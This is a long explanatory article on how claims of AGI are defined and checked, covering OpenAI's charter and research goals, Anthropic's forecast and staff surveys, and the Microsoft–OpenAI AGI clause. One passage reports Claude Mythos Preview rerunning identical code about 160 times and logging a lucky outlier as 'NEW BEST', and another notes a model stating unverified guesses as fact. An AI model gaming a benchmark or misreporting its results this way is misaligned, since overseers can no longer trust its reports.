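On the weekend after the launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026) describes the post as his most provocative statement of the AI boom. Huang credited the hardware as well as the model. According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026), OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and 400,000 more were coming.

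It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The two announcements don't strictly contradict each other, but if AGI had already arrived in the spring, Astra did not bring it about in September. The number of chips used in training is also mainly evidence of how many chips Nvidia sold, not of what a model can do across most kinds of work.

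### The charter definition

OpenAI's charter, a statement of its principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presents this definition alongside Brockman's remarks at the launch. The definition sounds more concrete than "as intelligent as a person" because economists measure work and its value, but anyone applying it to Astra would still have to make at least four decisions that the charter leaves open.

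OpenAI's charter does not limit its definition of AGI to mental work, although 凤凰网's account of the definition does. Suppose that 60 percent of an economy's wages go to work done at a computer, and that a system outperforms people at 80 percent of that work, measured by wages, but at no other work. The system then outperforms people at most computer work but at only 48 percent of all paid work, so it is AGI only if the definition excludes physical work such as nursing and plumbing.

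Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the phrase "economically valuable". She told Information Age that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition ranks productivity above care or ethical judgment. AI also affects wages. If a system can translate contracts for a few cents, clients will pay human translators less, and translation will make up a smaller share of the value of all work. AI could keep improving for years while the share of valuable work at which it beats people stays below half, because the work it masters becomes cheap. An examiner could avoid this by using the wages of a fixed year, but the result would then depend on which year was chosen.

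"Most" presumably means more than half, but it could refer to tasks or to jobs. If every job consisted of ten equally important tasks and a system beat people at nine of them, it would outperform people at 90 percent of tasks. Yet it might not outperform them at any whole job, because every job would still need a person for the tenth task.

This is close to what Brockman means by "jagged", so the choice of definition matters for real models. It also affects how much a particular failure counts against a claim of AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. If he is right, Astra falls short of any definition that requires all human cognitive abilities. It could still meet the charter's definition, because few employers pay for such things.

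A system that works for a week on one instruction is more autonomous than one that needs approval every ten minutes, but OpenAI's charter doesn't say how much autonomy makes a system "highly autonomous". It is also unclear whether the term refers to what a system could do or to how people use it. Brockman told Stratechery that human judgment, oversight and control are critical "to maintain forever". If OpenAI keeps to that, it may one day have a system that could run a department alone but is never allowed to. That system would be highly autonomous in its abilities but not in how people use it.

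"Humans" is as vague here as "a human" is in Musk's definition. It could also mean people with their usual tools, which now include AI, and it is much harder for Astra to outperform an accountant who uses Astra than one with a calculator. "Outperform" needs a measure too. A system that prepares a tax return slightly worse than an accountant, but in two minutes and for a dollar, outperforms the accountant on speed and cost but not on quality.

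Articles about the launch by Franzen, Forlini and Constantin give readers three different OpenAI definitions by which to judge Brockman's claim. Forlini paraphrases one as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work *as well as or better than* humans. This is much stricter about the share of work than the definition in Franzen's article, and slightly more lenient about performance. Constantin uses "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work or autonomy.

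The charter definition is still useful for clear cases. It rules out a chatbot that only answers trivia questions, and a system that outperformed leading professionals in every occupation with no supervision would clearly meet it. Astra lies somewhere in between, so whether it qualifies depends on the four decisions. When Legg said that Astra fell short of OpenAI's own definition and Brockman thought they were "there", the two may have disagreed less about Astra than about what the definition requires.

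### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI also has two goals that don't depend on the word AGI. In the fall of 2025, it announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and it plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

On September 6, three days after the Astra launch, OpenAI said it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

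This definition is more useful than the charter's. It covers one occupation and specifies how much direction the system may receive and how long the tasks would take a person. It compares the system with skilled researchers, and OpenAI employs many of them. The announcement also included a deadline that OpenAI could have missed, and it came from the company, unlike Brockman's remarks at the launch.

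As evidence, OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at a time, and that this use is growing faster than in its other teams. It also reports that the researchers write code faster and run more experiments. These figures show that they find the agents useful, but not that the agents can complete a three-day task. People can make heavy use of a tool that can't, and a very good autocomplete would also speed up coding.

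OpenAI's finding that agents take on increasingly complex tasks and succeed more often is more relevant, but it doesn't show whether they succeed often enough to meet the goal. The definition does not say whether the intern must complete most tasks that take a few days or only some of them. An agent that finishes one such task in ten "can" do them in one sense, but that success rate would be unacceptable for a human intern. OpenAI also warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these measurements suggest, because it has many other bottlenecks.

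OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the result itself, on tasks that outsiders don't see. An independent body could run a better test without much difficulty. It could collect 50 research tasks from unpublished projects, choosing tasks that each took a skilled researcher two to four days, give them to the agent, and have other researchers grade the results without knowing who or what produced them. If the agent completed 30 of the 50, its success rate would be 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. That would be too imprecise to show that the true rate is above half, but a few hundred tasks would be enough. A similar check of the charter definition would need tasks, human comparisons and graders for every major occupation.

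The 2028 goal will be harder to judge. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning (the method behind current AI models) and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). The description doesn't specify how long the system's tasks should be or how often it must succeed, and "advance" could cover anything from a small improvement in training speed to a new paradigm. "Supervision" raises the same problem as "highly autonomous". If a person suggests the idea and the system does the experiments, people can disagree about who did the research.

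When Kantrowitz asked in the spring about a system due in the fall, Brockman described it as doing "the full end-to-end" of a research scientist's work, but he also compared it to a junior researcher who goes astray without guidance. The first description fits the 2028 researcher and the second fits the intern. If OpenAI publishes in advance which of these abilities it will test in March 2028, and how, outsiders will be able to tell whether it succeeded.

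Even a clear success would not show that OpenAI had built AGI, because an excellent AI researcher, like the AI engineer that Musk wants to build, could be poor at most other work. The automated researcher's link to AGI is indirect, as a possible means of finding it. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI would tell the researcher to "go find AGI", Brockman replied, "something like that, to first order".

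## Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" and its staff surveys

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, forecasts "powerful AI" instead of AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the abilities such a system would have, and in March 2025 the company said it expected one by late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast is for a date, which is now arriving. Anthropic has also asked small groups of its staff whether particular Claude models could replace a junior researcher. The surveys cover one job rather than AGI, but Anthropic has given far more detail about who judged the model, and how, than Musk or Brockman has offered.

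### The list of abilities

Amodei gave the description in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, quotes four of its items:

- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
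- It can use everything available to a person working remotely, including text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials or direct experiments this way, with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them on its own, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, which take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

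Amodei's summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

This is a higher threshold than most definitions of AGI set. Musk's definition requires a system to do anything that a human with a computer can do, while Amodei's requires it to do such work better than the best humans. Someone who agrees with Brockman that Astra is AGI can therefore still expect powerful AI to be years away. The item about copies and speed depends on how many chips the developer has and how much computation the model needs, not on intelligence, so a model could have all the other abilities and miss this one because it costs too much to run.

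People can check this list item by item, and AI has already met parts of it. AI systems now prove previously unproved theorems, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. But people can disagree about which fields count toward "most relevant fields", so it is unclear whether a model that is better than any living mathematician but writes mediocre novels would qualify.

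### How sure was Anthropic?

Anthropic (2025) made this forecast in recommendations it sent on March 6, 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. The company wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a post about the submission, Anthropic was firmer, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and it attributed this view to Amodei's essay. As Redwood Research points out, Amodei had written only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that it might take much longer.

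These differences matter now that the date is close. "As soon as" gives only the earliest plausible date, so a later arrival would hardly prove the forecast wrong. "We expect" commits the company to a period that ends in a few months. The submission's "or 2027", without "early", would extend that period until next December.

The submission also stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Redwood Research interprets this as a probability of perhaps 80 percent. It thinks "we expect" suggests more than 50 percent, and "could" a substantial chance, perhaps more than 25 percent. For its analysis, it assumes that Anthropic meant about 50 percent for early 2027. That is a reasonable compromise, but Anthropic did not give this figure itself.

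It is also unclear whose belief the forecast expresses. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Apart from Clark and Amodei, Redwood Research knew of nobody at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so soon, though it thought many others there expected it only somewhat later.

In March 2025, Amodei had made a nearer forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" after twelve. After six months, Redwood Research judged that the 90 percent forecast had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. It also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's employees reported at the time that Claude made them only 20 to 40 percent faster, even though it probably wrote most of the code they committed.

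### When the forecast would fail

In the fall of 2025, Redwood Research tried to turn Amodei's list into something that people could observe. It inferred that powerful AI could do three kinds of work with little or no human help:

- advance AI research at least about as fast as human researchers would
- do the remote part of scientific research at any given company, in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

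If AI systems are obviously incapable of all this at the start of July 2027, Redwood will count the forecast as clearly false. This allows two extra months, since Redwood takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year. It expects AI research to be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside AI companies, because those companies will automate their own work as soon as they can. Automation of other industries could take longer to appear, since a model first has to learn how each business works.

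The weakness of these criteria is that Anthropic didn't write them. Redwood invited corrections and noted that Amodei might mean a system as smart as one brilliant person, which could do any single job but not replace a whole company of people who think differently from one another. If AI research still needs some human help in July 2027, Anthropic could say it had meant this weaker kind of system all along. It could have prevented that argument by publishing its own criteria in 2025.

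Redwood also worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen before then. It shortened the timeline of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, to 60 percent of its original length.

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | most tasks that take two weeks |
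| September 2026 | about 5 times | most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | not given here | all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | not given here | all or virtually all AI research |

Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent, mainly because the timeline ran far ahead of existing trends, including one measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Redwood expected December 2026 to look roughly like the table's row for March. Even if the June milestones had come true, it would have raised its estimate only to about 15 percent, because it expected the last steps of automation to be slow.

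If powerful AI does not arrive in time, that will be only weak evidence that Redwood understood the technology better than Anthropic. Redwood put the chance of this outcome at 94 percent and Anthropic, on Redwood's reading, put it at 50 percent, so it is less than twice as likely under Redwood's forecast. If powerful AI does arrive in time, that will be much stronger evidence for Anthropic's view, because that outcome is about eight times as likely under Anthropic's forecast as under Redwood's.

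### The forecast in December 2026

Anthropic's recent assessments of its own models suggest that powerful AI had not arrived by the fall of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a report on its abilities and risks, the *System Card* (2026). In that report, dated September 22, the company wrote that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Powerful AI, which would outperform Nobel Prize winners and work unsupervised for weeks, should be able to take over at least some of those jobs.

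Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of its AI development. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because research doesn't speed up as much as engineers do. Redwood Research estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might make AI progress only 70 percent faster, so September's fivefold speedup could have happened without doubling the pace of development.

METR's tests are a better guide. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the findings. METR thought that Mythos 5.1 could noticeably speed up researchers but probably could not "fully and reliably automate" the research behind frontier projects that take several weeks. The comparison with Redwood's table isn't exact, because whole research projects are harder than the engineering tasks in the table. Still, on the table's schedule, AI would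 have completed most months-long engineering tasks by then, and all research engineering three months later.

The forecast therefore looks likely to fail, though Redwood's deadline is nearly seven months away. An unreleased model could also fulfill it, and Anthropic has at least two that it doesn't plan to release. Mowshowitz (2026) doesn't accept Anthropic's modest view of its released models, either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he titled one part of his commentary on the November model "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

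Anthropic still writes as if very capable systems are coming soon. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company expressed alarm that the world seemed to be moving quickly toward "superhuman systems" without stronger safety mechanisms. It gave no date, so the statement can't be proven wrong.

### Asking staff whether a model could do the job

Anthropic began surveying its staff as part of a safety check. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 required extra precautions once a model could do the whole job of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic had used automated tests to show that earlier models could not do this, but Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the cutoff scores, above which the tests could no longer rule it out. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.604 against a cutoff of 0.6.

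According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the company recruited 18 technical employees, mainly from the 30 who used its coding agent, Claude Code, the most. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes, and estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic also asked them directly whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher.

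No respondent thought the model could be a complete replacement, though two called it a near-complete one, with significant caveats. The median respondent reported a productivity gain of 100 percent, or twice as much work. Users consistently found that the model did well on clearly specified tasks but lacked an employee's grasp of the overall goal.

Under the rule Anthropic had set, the survey would count against the model having crossed the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below three times. The rule was very permissive. Eight of the 18 participants could have said that the model could do the whole job, and the survey would still have counted against it as long as the median stayed below three times. Using the median also mattered, because the mean gain was 220 percent, or 3.2 times the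 output, which is over the limit. Anthropic also said it would consider qualitative reports, so it might not have applied the rule mechanically.

| Model | Staff asked | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | none said yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 5 did not choose "unlikely" within three months; after follow-up, 1 had still not answered directly |
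| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 said yes; 4 gave it a 50 percent chance after three months of further work on its tools |

Anthropic gave practical reasons for surveying its staff. It thought that a set of test tasks representing a researcher's whole job might cost more and work less well than measuring what the model did for its own researchers. Its existing tests were short, well-defined tasks, while a junior researcher also has to work with colleagues and stay on course for weeks. The company already relied on expert judgment for other risks, such as biological weapons.

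One of its examples from Mythos Preview shows what such tests can miss. Someone asked the model to speed up a piece of software. After optimizing it, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as "NEW BEST". A test that keeps only the best time would reward this behavior, even though a researcher who did the same would lose the trust of any colleague who read the notes.

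### Five answers that changed

The survey on Opus 4.6 mattered more than the earlier one because most of the automated tests were no longer informative. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its judgment that the model could not automate research primarily on the survey's 16 responses.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1 percent had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 49 percent. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, they might all have thought the chance was close to 50 percent.

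Five of the 16 participants chose something else. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the original statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

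Asking people what they meant is a good way to catch misunderstandings, but Anthropic asked only the five whose answers implied a more capable model. Some of the other 11 may have had too hard a threshold in mind, or might have raised their estimates after a conversation, but nobody checked. The follow-up could therefore correct overestimates of the model's capability but not underestimates. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

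The questionnaire may have biased answers in the same direction. Its title mentioned "ASL 4", Anthropic's next safety level, and it opened with a statement that staff answers were a main input for ruling that level in or out. The table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered each of these issues minor. It considered the answer options a significant issue, along with the staff's questionable ability to judge AI's effect on their own work.

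METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It based this on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model doing so. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing and left the criticism in.

### Mythos Preview and after

In April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four others thought the model had a 50 percent chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its tasks. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations would lower these numbers, as such conversations had before, but it held none this time. This makes the published answers more trustworthy, because people gave them without being questioned.

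These answers are the closest Anthropic's staff have come to a model claim, although the threshold is one junior job, not AGI. They also leave the group's average estimate very uncertain. Suppose the person who said yes was certain, and the 13 whose estimates Anthropic did not report all thought the chance was below 50 percent. The average across all 18 could then be anywhere from 17 percent, if those 13 all thought the chance was zero, to almost 53 percent, if they all thought it was just under 50.

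A larger sample would measure staff opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow that range. If the 18 people asked about Opus 4.5 had been a random sample of Anthropic's staff, a result of zero would still have been compatible with about 15 percent of all staff thinking the model could do the job. A survey of 500 would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't correct any blind spot the staff share.

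They also have a stake in the answer, because they work for the company that sells the model and a "yes" could mean more safety work before a release. This pressure was probably mild for Opus 4.5, since Anthropic had already decided to write the additional risk reports for clearly more capable models regardless. The staff may also overrate the model. On average, they estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR suspected was too high. Heavy users of Claude Code know the model well, but they may also be biased in its favor because they chose to use it so much.

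The job is hard to define. Anthropic's wording changed from "a junior ML researcher" to an L4 to an "entry-level Research Scientist or Engineer", and outsiders don't know what people in those positions do day to day. Someone who thinks of the job as coding will rate the model higher than someone who thinks of it as spending a month working out which experiment is worth running. If junior researchers now give most of their coding to Claude, their job increasingly consists of what Claude can't do, so the threshold rises with each model. OpenAI's definition of a research intern partly avoids this problem because it specifies the length of a task instead of a position.

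By the time of Mythos Preview, the survey no longer matched Anthropic's formal threshold. Under a policy adopted in February 2026, the company asks whether a model could replace *all* its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI is dramatically speeding up progress, for example by doubling it. A model that can't do an entry-level job can't replace everyone, so the survey could still support a finding that the threshold had not been met, but a unanimous "yes" would not have shown that it had. Anthropic based its decision mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgment was "inherently difficult" to make clear to outsiders.

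For Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures at work, sorted by type. In the largest group shown, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. For Mythos 5.1 in September, the company reported no staff vote and again relied mainly on its own daily use of the model. It also used CoBench, a test in which a model sees Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past moment and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Unlike the survey, CoBench has a known right answer for each problem, but it covers only one part of the job, so a score above 85 percent would not show that a model could do the rest.

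## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made valuable rights depend on whether a model was AGI, whereas Musk and Brockman owe nobody money if they are wrong about that. At first, OpenAI's board had the sole right to decide. The companies later added a test based on profit, then agreed that outside experts would check any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 removed AGI from the contract.

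### What Microsoft could lose

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but only technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license anything it built, and that the point of licensing was to pay for the work on AGI. OpenAI had insisted on the AGI condition, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The condition was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company, as The Decoder explains.

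The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which has nearly the same wording as the one in OpenAI's charter and leaves the same questions open.

OpenAI's board had the power to settle those questions, although OpenAI was itself a party to the contract. This was less one-sided than it sounds, because the board belonged to a nonprofit whose stated mission was to benefit humanity, not investors. But Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, and Fortune (2025) describes the board's power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights.

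Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that AGI would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The Decoder mentions only its *exclusive* rights, a much smaller loss, since Microsoft could have kept selling the technology alongside competitors.

### A definition in dollars

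In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion, and the companies added a second, profit-based definition, "Sufficient AGI". The news site The Information described it in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems "have the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

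Several reports of the clause left out the word "ability". heise online's *General artificial intelligence* reported that a model would count as AGI once it generated at least $100 billion in profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* also took the clause to require actual profits, and concluded that AGI might be many years away because OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. But a company can lose money while owning a system that could earn large profits. A later Decoder article on the contract, from 2025, explained that the AI didn't have to generate the profits, and that OpenAI's board only had to determine that it could.

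The amount came from limits on what investors could earn. Fortune reported that OpenAI had capped its first backers' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft's target was lower, at roughly seven times its investment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in court, that put the target at $92 billion on about $13 billion invested.

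California Insider reports that the target was due to rise with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until Microsoft reached it. Four 20 percent increases would turn $92 billion into about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI threshold rose with the target, a system good enough to count as AGI in 2025 might not have counted in 2029.

A threshold that rises by a fifth every year makes sense as a condition for repayment, though no theory of intelligence would predict it. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had something valuable enough to pay it back.

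Profit can overstate or understate how close a system is to AGI. A system that only designed drugs might be able to earn $100 billion. If three competitors released similar systems in the same month and prices collapsed, a system as capable as people at every kind of mental work might earn less than that. The wording that The Information published also gives no time limit, so a product that makes $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 20 years even if it were not very intelligent.

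The test depended on the "ability" to earn profits, so applying it required a forecast of prices, costs and competition. OpenAI and Microsoft could disagree about that forecast as easily as about intelligence. A test of profits already earned would at least have been easy to apply, because an accountant could have added them up.

### The dispute in 2025

By mid-2025 the clause was delaying OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for the change. Microsoft wanted the clause removed, and OpenAI refused, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025).

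The two chief executives also disagreed about how close AGI was, and each held the view that suited his company. Altman suggested that it was near. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed this as hype and said the real test would be global economic growth of 10 percent a year. The world economy usually grows by about 3 percent, so this threshold is far higher than the contract's. It would also have protected Microsoft for longer, because businesses take years to reorganize around a new technology even when it works.

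OODA Loop, citing a newspaper report, says OpenAI's executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* reports that the company considered basing a declaration on a coding agent. An agent that only writes software would hardly outperform people at most economically valuable work, but the board had the right to decide that it did.

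Both men may have been sincere. Nadella had reasons unrelated to the contract to doubt that AGI was near, and Altman had been optimistic about it for years. But once billions of dollars depended on the answer, neither man's opinion was very useful as evidence about the technology.

### OpenAI declares, a panel verifies

The companies settled the dispute on October 28, 2025. Microsoft supported the restructuring and received about 27 percent of OpenAI. In return, OpenAI gave up its sole power to decide whether it had reached AGI. According to OpenAI's (2025) summary of the new terms, the company would first declare AGI, and an "independent expert panel" would then verify the declaration. Some rights depended on the declaration and others on the verification.

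| Right or payment | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | after 2032, with or without AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| The agreement to share revenue | when the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including Azure's exclusivity for OpenAI's API | at "AGI" |
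| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | when OpenAI declared AGI |

Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and the API lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their software. The announcement did not say whether the exclusive rights would end at the declaration or only once the panel had agreed. If the panel had rejected a declaration, or taken a year to decide, the companies could have argued about who could sell what in the meantime.

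The agreement changed who would judge whether AGI had been reached and reduced the contractual consequences of that judgment. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the earlier contract had reportedly barred until 2030.

Microsoft still had good reason to hope the panel would reject a declaration of AGI. Microsoft owned 27 percent of OpenAI, so, ignoring taxes, it would lose about 73 cents of each dollar of shared revenue that OpenAI stopped paying it. OpenAI's other shareholders would gain the same amount, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early.

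The announcement gives almost no other details about the panel, as TechRadar pointed out at the time. The companies did not publish who would sit on it, who would choose and pay the members, whether they had to be unanimous, or what evidence they would see. The evidence matters because a panel that could run its own tests on the model for six months would be a much better judge than one that read OpenAI's test results in a few days.

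Microsoft and OpenAI also did not publish the criteria the panel would have used. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not repeat the definition. The 2019 contract doesn't settle the question, because the companies later amended the deal. The panel might have had to judge the share of valuable work at which a system outperforms people, the system's potential profits, or both, and these judgments require different experts.

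Another unpublished detail is whether OpenAI could have tried again after a rejection. Suppose each panel had a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a model that isn't AGI. If OpenAI could submit five such models to five separate panels, the chance that at least one would be approved would be about 41 percent. The published terms also gave Microsoft no way to call a panel if OpenAI built AGI and chose not to declare it, though Microsoft would rarely have wanted to.

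No public evidence shows that the panel ever judged a model. Altman told Forbes in early 2026, while these terms were in force, that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI. Taken literally, that remark might have been the first step toward ending the revenue share, so he had a practical reason to call it "spiritual" afterward.

### Dates instead of AGI

On April 27, 2026, two months after saying that nothing about the AGI process had changed, the companies announced another amendment. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI and would keep a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license would become non-exclusive.

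Neither that announcement nor the matching one from Microsoft mentions AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported that it was. This is the natural reading, since the remaining payments and license now have fixed end dates, and no expert panel has to decide when those dates arrive.

The companies said they wanted a simpler partnership with more flexibility and certainty, and they stressed the "greater predictability" of the new terms. They did not say that AGI had proved impossible to define or that the panel had had problems.

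Removing AGI from the contract was one part of a larger bargain, and perhaps not the part that either side cared about most. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), this was at least the third revision since the start of 2025. Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and the amendment let it sell all its products through them.

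The change did make it easier for OpenAI to talk publicly about AGI. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September, he could add that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether he was declaring AGI under the contract.

### Impossible to verify, or too risky to keep?

Microsoft and OpenAI spent years on the AGI clause, with ample money, good lawyers and direct access to the models. They tried three ways of deciding whether AGI had been reached, which were a description of AGI, an amount of money and a panel, and then gave up. Their failure might suggest that nobody can verify AGI.

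But companies also avoid risks whose outcomes are easy to verify. If $10 billion in a contract depended on a coin toss, both sides could agree on how the coin had landed, but most finance departments would still want the toss removed. Uncertainty about AGI made it harder for Microsoft to plan products and for OpenAI to tell investors how much of its revenue it would keep. Both had reason to prefer fixed dates even if the panel would have made no mistakes.

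Contracts can also work with vague terms. Merger agreements often let a buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" in the other company, and a judge decides whether one has happened if the two sides disagree. An AGI panel could have decided in the same way whether AGI had been reached. Its verdict would have settled what the companies owed each other, but people who use other definitions of AGI would have had no reason to accept it.

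Musk's case against OpenAI did not test the definition of AGI either. The Information reported that AGI was central to the mission Musk accused OpenAI of betraying, but that judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury "this isn't a technical case". The court had to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, which did not require deciding what AGI was or whether OpenAI had built it.

The episode is therefore weak evidence that AGI can't be verified, and better evidence that verification is hard to arrange between parties with opposite interests. The terms on which the two companies gave it up may also reveal something about what they believed. Suppose the remaining revenue share was worth $20 billion to Microsoft if the panel never verified AGI, and nothing if it did so immediately. If Microsoft put the chance of verification at 10 percent, it would expect to lose $2 billion because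 of the clause and would pay up to that amount to remove it. If OpenAI put the chance at 50 percent, it would expect to save $10 billion and would want at least that much to give the clause up, so the two could not agree on a price.

OpenAI's leaders did agree in the end, possibly because they thought verification before 2030 was less likely than their public remarks about AGI implied. Or they may have been confident in the technology but unsure that the panel would verify it as AGI. The cap on payments and the freedom to sell through other clouds may also have been worth more to OpenAI than the clause, however likely it thought AGI was.

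## Tests proposed for deciding whether a model is AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI never published how the expert panel in their contract would have examined a model. Researchers have proposed several tests that such a panel could have used. One adapts human intelligence tests to machines, another measures how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar games, and a third, from Google DeepMind, would rank models against a large sample of people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has instead tested models on its employees' work.

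### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and the AI critic Gary Marcus both helped write it, though they disagree about much else.

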